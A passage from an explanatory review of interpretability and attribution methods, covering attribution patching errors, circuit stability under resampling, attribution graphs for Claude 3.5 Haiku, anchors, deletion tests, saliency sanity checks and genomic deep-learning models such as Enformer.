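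Let *a* be the head's activation on the Barcelona prompt and *a*′ its activation on the Beijing prompt. Let *M*(*x*) be the output, such as the log-probability of "Spain", when the head's activation is set to *x* and the prompt stays the same. The head's effect is *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*).

Measuring this takes a separate run for every component at every token. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching avoids these runs with a first-order Taylor approximation:

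$$M(a')-M(a)\approx\nabla M(a)\cdot(a'-a)$$

This is the earlier estimate for replacing a token, applied to an internal activation instead of the embedding. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component, because the backward pass gives all their gradients at once.

The second prompt acts as a baseline. Suppose a head detects that the answer should be a country, and its activation is the same for Barcelona and Beijing. Both kinds of patching then give it a score of zero, even though the answer "Spain" may depend on it. If the second prompt were about Barcelona's mayor instead, the same head could score highly.

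### When the estimate misses a component

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching fails to detect important components. One is saturated attention. An attention head computes a match score for each token it can attend to, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one token's score changes, its weight follows a sigmoid curve, so the gradient at a saturated weight badly underestimates a large drop in that weight, as in the earlier sigmoid example.

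They fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the heads together takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

The other reason is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.0 directly but lowers it by 0.9 through its influence on later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

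They call the method with both repairs AtP\*. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. Cancellation tended to depend on the pair of prompts, so the second repair helped less when they averaged over many pairs.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the network after the patched component. With δ = *a*′ − *a* and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of *M*, the error of the first-order estimate is

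$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{T}H\delta+\text{a smaller remainder}$$

*H*, the downstream curvature, depends on everything between the component and the output. It was almost unrelated to the curvature of a neuron's own activation function (a correlation of 0.04), and using the activation function's curvature as a correction produced errors above 750%.

Zhang and Wang instead compute the second-order term for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. If the replacement is large, they divide it into several steps and correct each one. Integrated gradients also follows the path from *a* to *a*′ but uses only first derivatives. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

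| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

The names task is indirect object identification, a standard test. Given "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Jessica". Five second-order steps and ten steps of integrated gradients use the same number of backward passes per head, and they were similarly accurate. Both methods removed nearly all of the error for GPT-2 but left most of it for facts in Gemma. On the names task in Pythia, a single second-order step more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large.

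Errors of this size can change which parts a researcher reports. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction raised it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag unreliable estimates. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate, so a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The misplaced head had a ratio of 1.32. On Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

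None of these repairs makes a score apply to new prompts. Even a perfect repair would only reproduce the result of activation patching for one pair of prompts, and the component's effect could differ for another pair.

### Circuits from resampled data

To explain how a model performs a whole task, researchers usually average patching scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections between components, which form a sub-network called a circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat the circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it would change with different data.

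When the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small was computed prompt by prompt, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When the effects were estimated with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce a standard deviation of 50% of the mean to an error of about 5%. That small error is still enough to reorder connections with similar scores, which changes the circuit if some of them are near the cut-off.

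Méloux and colleagues then extracted circuits from GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters, using many versions of the data. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

| Change to the data | Overlap between circuits | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
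|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than collecting new prompts did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. They did not paraphrase one of the three tasks, so the last row is not fully comparable with the others.

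The method's settings mattered even more. In a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two sets of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the same Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs.

That overlap exaggerates the disagreement slightly, because even a 10-connection circuit entirely inside a 28-connection one would score only 0.36. Some of the other circuits were also too inaccurate to provide much evidence about the model. For the names task, the Llama circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Their instability is a good reason to distrust the method at those settings, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a stable mechanism.

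*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) supports this distinction. It tested circuits that kept 5% of a model's connections, using the same kind of prompts that had produced them. On a faithfulness scale where 0 means no better than removing every connection, 17 of 59 circuits from plain attribution patching scored below 0.3. All 69 circuits from integrated gradients scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90.

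*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that better scoring can reduce the variation in circuits caused by resampling, but that the variation caused by rewriting prompts to a different template is hard to remove. It suggests that a circuit covering every version of a task may therefore be impossible to find. Méloux and colleagues, however, found high overlap between circuits for paraphrased prompts, so whether a circuit still holds probably depends on how much the prompts are reworded.

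### One neuron, several meanings

Describing what a circuit does requires interpreting its parts. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for a shared pattern. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that neurons in BERT's final layer often seemed to encode one simple concept on one dataset and a different concept on another. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

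Suppose a neuron responds strongly to sentences about sport and equally strongly to sentences about contracts. In a collection of match reports, the sentences that activate it most will all be about sport, and in a collection of court judgments they will all be about contracts. A label based on either collection will describe the neuron correctly there but miss its other meaning, because that collection contains no sentences that would reveal it.

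The survey also reports that BERT's representations of sentences cluster by dataset, and that a simple classifier can tell from the representations which dataset a sentence came from. However, it reports that some directions in BERT's activation space kept a consistent meaning across datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this by drawing its prompts from the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, and checking that each neuron's top prompts come from at least two of those kinds. It also studies only neurons that promote one specific next token, because their role is less likely to change with the subject. Both precautions reduce the risk that an interpretation fails on other prompts, but checking only two kinds of text could miss another meaning that a neuron has elsewhere.

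### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can simplify a network's internal activity and study the simpler version instead of interpreting neurons one by one. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such simplifications keep working on new kinds of input. They trained transformers on controlled tasks, including sequences of balanced brackets and code completion, and held back inputs that required systematic generalisation. They then simplified the models by reducing the number of dimensions in the activations or grouping similar activations together.

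The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar inputs and consistently less well on the held-back ones. One plausible reason is that dimensionality reduction keeps the directions in which activations vary most across the sampled inputs. A direction that hardly varies there may still be necessary for handling deeply nested brackets.

The simplified version sometimes failed to generalise when the original model did, which would make the model look less capable than it was. In other cases the simplified version generalised better than the original, so a researcher studying it might conclude that the model had learned a general rule when it had not.

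### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs also describe a simplified model, but this one is built to match the original exactly on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute is made of artificial neurons called features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, and only a hundred or so are active on any token. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features.

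When a small 18-layer test model had its MLP layers replaced in this way, it predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, from a set that left out the easy ones. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add the difference between the true MLP output and the substitute's output at every layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt. The model divides its activations by these denominators to keep them at a standard scale.

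After these adjustments, the total input to a feature *t* is a plain sum over everything that feeds into it:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of an earlier feature *s* and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the weight of its connection to *t*. Prompt tokens and the added corrections enter the sum in the same way. Each term is one arrow in the graph. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that *h<sub>t</sub>* must pass before feature *t* becomes active.

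The connection weights are specific to the prompt because they include the fixed attention patterns. Suppose a feature on the word "Dallas" can influence a feature on the last word only through one attention head, and the learned weights along that path multiply to 2. If the head gives "Dallas" 90% of its attention, the connection has a weight of 1.8. On a prompt where the head gives it 10%, the connection has a weight of 0.2, although the learned weights are the same. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, gives the same reason for why each of its graphs holds for only one prompt.

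The local replacement model matches the original's output exactly only because of the added corrections, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges farther away. To measure how quickly the replacement diverges, they perturbed the activations in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The errors grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects.

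A simpler test, switching off individual features in the original model, gave a better result. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the explanation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds attributions for the attention patterns, which confirmed some earlier hypotheses that the first graphs could not test. Many questions about attention circuits remain open.

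Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and they suspect but cannot guarantee that it operates in others. In their best-known example, the model chooses the last word of a rhyming line before it starts writing the line. They found features for such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the substitute model may lack features for those words.

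### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

Some connections in an attribution graph are the same for every prompt. If one feature's influence on another doesn't pass through an attention head or a third feature, the weight between them depends only on the trained substitute. In principle, a researcher could study these global weights without choosing any prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues found most of the connections between features hard to interpret. Millions of features write to and read from the same set of numbers, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs never active together. For one feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

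To filter out such connections, they multiply the global weight *V<sub>ij</sub>* from feature *i* to feature *j* by a measure of how active *i* is when *j* is active:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But the adjusted weights depend on the inputs again, because the averages come from a sample of text. A weight of 5 becomes 0 if the two features are never active together in the sample, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the first feature averages 20 when the second is active. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that some tiny weights became strong connections in this way. The adjustment also misses cases where one feature consistently prevents another from becoming active, since the two are never active together.

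Global weights were much clearer for addition, because Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only the features that were active on at least ten of these sums, and most of the connections between those features were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed into features for answers ending in 5.

The complete set of inputs also exposed mistakes in the labels. Based on ordinary text examples, the researchers had mislabeled one of the "6 plus 9" features as representing any sum ending in 5. Similar mistakes would be harder to notice for a concept such as a harmful request, because nobody can list every input for it.

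### Testing internal explanations on other prompts

The usual defence of single-prompt explanations is that they are hypotheses researchers can test on other prompts. One way to do this is to transfer features from one prompt to another. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku first identifies Texas and then its capital, Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

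This is good evidence that the features have the same role in both prompts, because the intervention produced a specific answer that neither it nor the graph was fitted to produce. However, the two prompts differ by only one word. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because the replacement features fit the mechanism less naturally. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* also swapped entities in two graphs about capitals, and its results suggest that features in early and late layers differ in how well they generalise.

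Researchers can also look for features that recur across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger substitutes tended to have more specialised features, so a single concept can be split among many features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generalisation they detect as a lower bound, since two different features may belong to the same mechanism.

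Later studies found more in common between prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) built graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment on 100 prompts each. The graphs differed somewhat between prompts, but the features that best predicted a concept appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. That baseline is easy to beat, since most features are rarely active. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions, and found that the two kinds shared an average of 73% of the attention heads representing the task. One head in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model promoted words related to "cities" for both kinds of prompt about capitals, and words related to "companies" for a task about products and their makers.

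Circuits can be tested over a whole distribution of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits found with words of one frequency, such as common words, on prompts with words of another frequency. Transfer efficiency was 0.81 to 0.99. To check that the test could detect a real difference in mechanism, the study also trained small models to answer the same prompts either by copying a word from the prompt or by giving a memorised answer, depending on the first token.

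| Circuits compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same route, different samples of prompts | 0.79 |
| Different routes | 0.21 |

Circuits for the same route had a transfer efficiency of 0.999, even though about 12% of the connections in each were missing from the other. This weakens the case for judging circuits by overlap alone. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. These circuits would narrowly miss that standard, even though they are nearly interchangeable.

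*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) takes the strongest position in favour of generalisation. It argues that circuits are stable structures in a model's weights, and that the same components recall capitals whether the question is about France or Germany. But different prompts can use different parts of the same fixed weights. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in the names task. The circuits fell into distinct groups by prompt format, although many of the signals passed between components recurred across formats.

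Most of this evidence comes from short, formulaic tasks where each prompt has one right answer. In those tasks, a core set of components often carries over to similar prompts, but the complete list of connections does not. Nobody has shown comparable stability for open-ended writing or long chains of reasoning.

Even on simple tasks, a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well on the prompts used to choose it may do worse on others. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by automated searches. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score performed worse on held-out prompts. In one setting, choosing the better-scoring circuit from such a pair lowered held-out performance by 11.75 percentage points on average.

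## How can a local explanation be tested beyond its region?

Anyone who can run a model can test an explanation on inputs that were not used to produce it. They must first state how the output should change when the input changes, because a list of scores alone does not specify this.

### A procedure

1. Write down the claim, the region where it should hold and a way to draw random inputs from that region. "These letters matter" is too vague to fail. "In a 1% mutation library around this sequence, the network still classifies the sequence as active" can turn out to be false.
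2. Draw fresh inputs from the region and measure how far the explanation's predictions lie from the model's outputs.
3. Measure the same error for a trivial rule, such as one that always predicts the most common output.
4. Widen or shift the region in steps, and record where the error rises.
5. Choose inputs that should break the claim if it is wrong, and run the model on them.

In the sequence with two redundant sites, ISM gives every letter a score of zero. One reader might conclude that the sequence stays active whatever mutations it has. Another, who knows only about site A, might claim that the sequence is active exactly when A is intact. The table shows how often each claim is wrong.

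| Sequences sampled | "Always active" | "Active exactly when A is intact" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% mutation | 0.5% | 6% |
| 5% mutation | 9% | 21% |
| 10% mutation | 27% | 25% |
| 20% mutation | 62% | 17% |
| Uniformly random DNA | 99.99% | 0.006% |

The first claim does well near the original sequence but fails further away. The second claim's accuracy seems to recover in random DNA only because almost every random sequence lacks both sites. Even a rule that always predicts "inactive" is wrong for just 0.012% of random sequences. Step 5 reveals the mistake in one run, since inserting site B into a random sequence without A gives an output of 1.

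For numerical outputs, the size of the error is worth reporting as well as *R*². When the mutation rate rises from 1% to 10%, the typical error of the best additive fit to the redundant sites grows from 0.06 to 0.25, because the outputs vary much more in the wider library. Its *R*² is also much higher at 10%, so *R*² alone would make the fit look better.

### What random samples certify

If *p* is the true rate of disagreement between explanation and model, and *p̂* is the rate in *n* independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality states that

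$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting ε and the right-hand side both to 0.05 gives the 738 samples mentioned earlier. Someone who tests five regions and wants all five estimates to hold at once needs 1,060 samples from each. If 738 samples contain no disagreements, the true disagreement rate is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence.

These guarantees cover only the distribution that produced the samples. For a 249-letter sequence, mutants with six or more changes make up about 4% of a library with a 1% mutation rate but about 38% of one with a 2% rate. An explanation that failed on exactly these mutants would look excellent on the 1% library and poor on the 2% library.

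A test inside the region can also miss rare failures. The two replacements that reversed CLIPNET's prediction at the PIK3R3 promoter occur together in about one of every 90,000 sequences in a 1% library, so a random sample of 738 would have less than a 1% chance of including that pair. Random sampling is good for estimating how often an explanation fails, but finding a particular failure usually requires a guess about where to look.

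All of this requires access to the model, since an outside auditor who cannot choose the inputs may need far more of them.

### Anchors

Most attribution maps come without a stated region or error rate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explanations that report both. An anchor is a rule *A*, made of conditions that the input *x* meets. Given a distribution 𝒟 of altered inputs *z* and a classifier *F*, they define

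$$\text{precision}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big[F(z)=F(x)\,\big|\,A(z)\big],\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big[A(z)\big]$$

Precision is how often the prediction stays the same when the rule holds, and coverage is how often the rule holds. The user sets a minimum precision, 95% in the paper, and the algorithm looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet it. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each stage it runs the model on just enough samples to tell which ten candidates are the most precise, and keeps those.

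For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad". The algorithm tests it by replacing the other words with random words of the same part of speech. If either anchor word is missing from a new review, the explanation makes no prediction. A LIME explanation of the same review gives "not" a positive weight, which a reader could wrongly apply to "not good".

Anchors also depend on the sampled region. In the redundant-site example, the anchor "site A is intact" has 100% precision in every library, but its coverage falls from nearly every sequence at a 1% mutation rate to almost none in random DNA.

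Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets, with three types of model for each. On held-out rows where an anchor applied, it predicted the model's output correctly 93–99.7% of the time on average. When LIME explanations were applied to every row, they were right 66–81% of the time. But the anchors covered only 1–29% of rows on average. For one prediction close to a decision boundary, the anchor needed nine conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else. The held-out rows came from the same datasets as the altered inputs, so the experiment did not test the anchors under a shift in the data.

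### Deletion tests and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often test attributions by deleting the words with the highest scores. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the important words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, so lower is better.

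Both measures run the model on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explain its predictions by masking. Every explanation compares a word with a lone mask token, which never appeared during this training. Two copies trained from different random starting weights might give the mask token different probabilities of being positive, such as 0.9 and 0.2. If both copies learned to give a word a probability of 0.95, the word would score 0.05 in the first copy and 0.75 in the second.

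Hase and colleagues accept that the fall in confidence is a fact about one particular network. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, and here it partly reflects the random seed.

Their remedy is to pair every training example with a copy that has most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets, but it made the networks up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Much of the original score therefore seems to have come from inputs that confused the network. The drawback, as with robust training, is that the explanations now describe a different network.

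A method can also score well on deletion tests by optimising for the test itself. Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Both methods used the same number of passes through the network, typically 1,000.

### Maps that ignore the model

A simpler check is whether a map depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used two tests on image classifiers, and a map that depends on the model should change in both. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down through the layers. The other trains the network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise.

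Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked convincing but closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones. Multiplying by the input helps to preserve such outlines, because a pixel with a value of zero scores zero in any network. One-hot DNA has a 1 at every position, so it cannot produce this misleading effect.

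In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later disputed how much the check proves. They pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. They built tasks with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave different maps for trained and untrained networks, and it highlighted the correct object.

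*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raised two further problems. Pure noise does very well on the check, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. And if the untouched lower layers ignore part of an image, no network built on top of them can respond to that part, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In the paper's test, which replaced patches of an image with blurred ones, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients.

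The check can therefore give reason to doubt a method, but it cannot rank the methods that pass. Recent work uses it in this limited way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it as a complementary diagnostic, and Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting it with one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

### Planted motifs and point mutations

Researchers can test attribution methods on artificial DNA because they know which motifs they planted. However, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) showed in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models in Regulatory Genomics* that the results depend on how realistic the sequences are. They took accessible stretches of DNA from five human cell lines, located the likely motifs, shuffled everything else and put the motifs back in their original places. They then compared 19 versions of attribution methods.

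A method based on GradCAM did well in an earlier simulation, where the network only had to find one short motif, but did poorly on the new data. GradCAM gives a motif detector inside the network the same weight wherever it responds, whereas in real regulatory DNA a motif's position and neighbours matter.

The planted features can also differ from the ones the network uses. DeepLIFT found the planted motifs slightly better than ISM did. Prakash and colleagues suggest that one mutation may be too little to disrupt some motifs, which would mean that ISM misses motifs the network uses. But they also suggest that some planted motifs may lack the surroundings they need to have an effect, in which case ISM is right to give them low scores. The networks' AUROCs were 0.77 to 0.85, so they could easily have failed to learn some of the planted motifs. The planted shortcuts in text were a firmer test,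 because the models' near-perfect accuracy on the shortcut examples showed that they had learned the rule.

Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (*Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, 2022) tested the network first instead of using planted motifs. Their network reads 203 letters and predicts whether a cell would start building a protein at a particular ATG. They took 1,195 true start sites that the network had classified correctly and made every possible single-letter change outside the ATG, which produced 717,000 mutants. The prediction flipped in 18,682 of them.

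They computed maps for each flipped mutant with seven methods and checked whether the highest-scoring letter lay in the mutated codon, a group of three letters. Near the start site, they accepted any letter of the Kozak sequence, a pattern that helps the cell recognise that site. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the inputs by passing it back through the layers. Gradient SHAP is similar to expected gradients, and deconvolution is an older method related to Guided Backpropagation.

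| Method | All mutations | New stop codons | Other changes after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 45.1% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 44.3% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 42.0% | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| DeepLIFT | 41.9% | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| Gradient SHAP | 36.4% | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Deconvolution | 27.8% | 60.2% | 1.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 7.0% | 11.4% | 2.5% |

A randomly chosen letter would fall in the right codon about 1.5% of the time, so even the best methods did little better than chance on the mutations in the last column. Ozbulak and colleagues do not explain why the results for stop codons differ.

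One possible reason is that the test uses a map of one sequence to explain the difference between two. A premature stop codon ends the protein early, so it is strong evidence against a start site, and a map of the mutant can highlight it. Another mutation may only have moved a sequence across a threshold it was already close to. In that case, the highest score is at some other letter, so a faithful map would fail the test.

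### Testing the model instead of the explanation

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still mislead a biologist, because the model may be wrong. A model's accuracy also depends on which sequences researchers test it on. A network can do well when comparing different genes, whose sequences are almost entirely different, but badly when comparing two people's copies of the same gene, which differ at scattered positions.

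In *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) gave Enformer the genomes of 839 people and compared its predictions with gene activity in their brains. Across 13,397 genes, its predictions from the reference genome had a correlation of 0.58 with average activity. For individual genes, the correlation across people averaged 0.01. The predictions were significantly related to the measurements for 598 genes, but for 195 of these (33%), the relationship had the wrong sign.

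A much simpler method shows that the data contained a signal. It fits a separate linear model of common variants to each gene, using measurements from other people. On the 1,570 genes where both methods could run, its mean correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.02 for Enformer.

Sasse and colleagues then used attribution to find out what had gone wrong. They first checked the scores against the model: adding up the scores of a person's variants reproduced Enformer's own predictions reasonably well for 95% of the genes they examined. In 85% of 256 genes, five or fewer variants drove the predicted differences between people. Where Enformer had the direction wrong, these variants almost always had predicted effects opposite to those seen in the population, so the error was in the model and not in the explanations.

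In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) tested four networks on data from 421 people and 3,259 genes and found the same weakness in all four. The networks often predicted different directions for the same gene. This suggests that the errors came from noise in the predicted effects, since a gene that was hard to model would be more likely to cause the same error in all four.

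One suspected cause is that training on a single reference genome gives networks no examples of how people differ at the same position. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, report that training on measurements matched to each person's genome helps. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, fine-tuned a network called Variformer on such data. Nagai and colleagues, in a 2026 review of the field, report that fine-tuning improves predictions for the genes and people in the training data, but that this improvement carries over poorly to other genes and populations. They attribute this partly to inheritance, which keeps human variation within narrow, highly correlated neighbourhoods around the reference genome.

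### Has attribution helped engineers?

Some interpretability researchers argue that attribution has rarely helped anyone build or repair a model. An attribution map shows which parts of existing inputs matter, but an engineer might learn as much by noting which test examples the model fails on. Maps also offer little help with inputs far from those already tested.

A benchmark by Casper and colleagues (2023) gives this criticism some support. They trained an image classifier to respond to a planted trigger, then measured how closely 16 attribution methods marked the trigger's location. Most beat an edge detector most of the time, but only one consistently beat a blank map. The measure is strict, because a person could notice the trigger from a map that marked only part of it.

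Some local explanations have led to findings that people could test. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) used word scores to help people find small changes to a text that would fool a language classifier. The approach worked, although it took a lot of human effort and searched only close to existing examples. In the Enformer analysis, attribution reduced thousands of puzzling predictions to a few variants per gene that researchers could check. LIME pointed to a specific fault in a newsgroup classifier, its reliance on message headers, and word counts then supported this finding.

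The user study of anchors comes closer to comparing explanations directly with reading examples. Its 26 participants, all students with some training in machine learning, looked at ten predictions from a model and then tried to predict its output for new cases, with the option to answer "I don't know". Afterwards they saw one explanation and tried again. The table shows the results for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

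| Help given | Cases attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 80% | 55% |
| One LIME explanation added | 89% | 68% |
| One anchor added | 43% | 100% |

Participants predicted about 43% of all cases correctly with or without an anchor, but anchors removed the wrong predictions because participants could tell when the rule did not apply. With LIME, they predicted about 61% of cases correctly and 28% wrongly. After a second explanation, the two methods were about equally precise on this model (87% for anchors and 90% for LIME), but anchors were more precise on a model that predicted whether released prisoners would reoffend (96% to 73%). Participants always saw the explanations after a round without them, so practice may account for some of the improvement over examples alone. They also only had to predict the models' outputs, which is easier than finding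 and fixing a fault.
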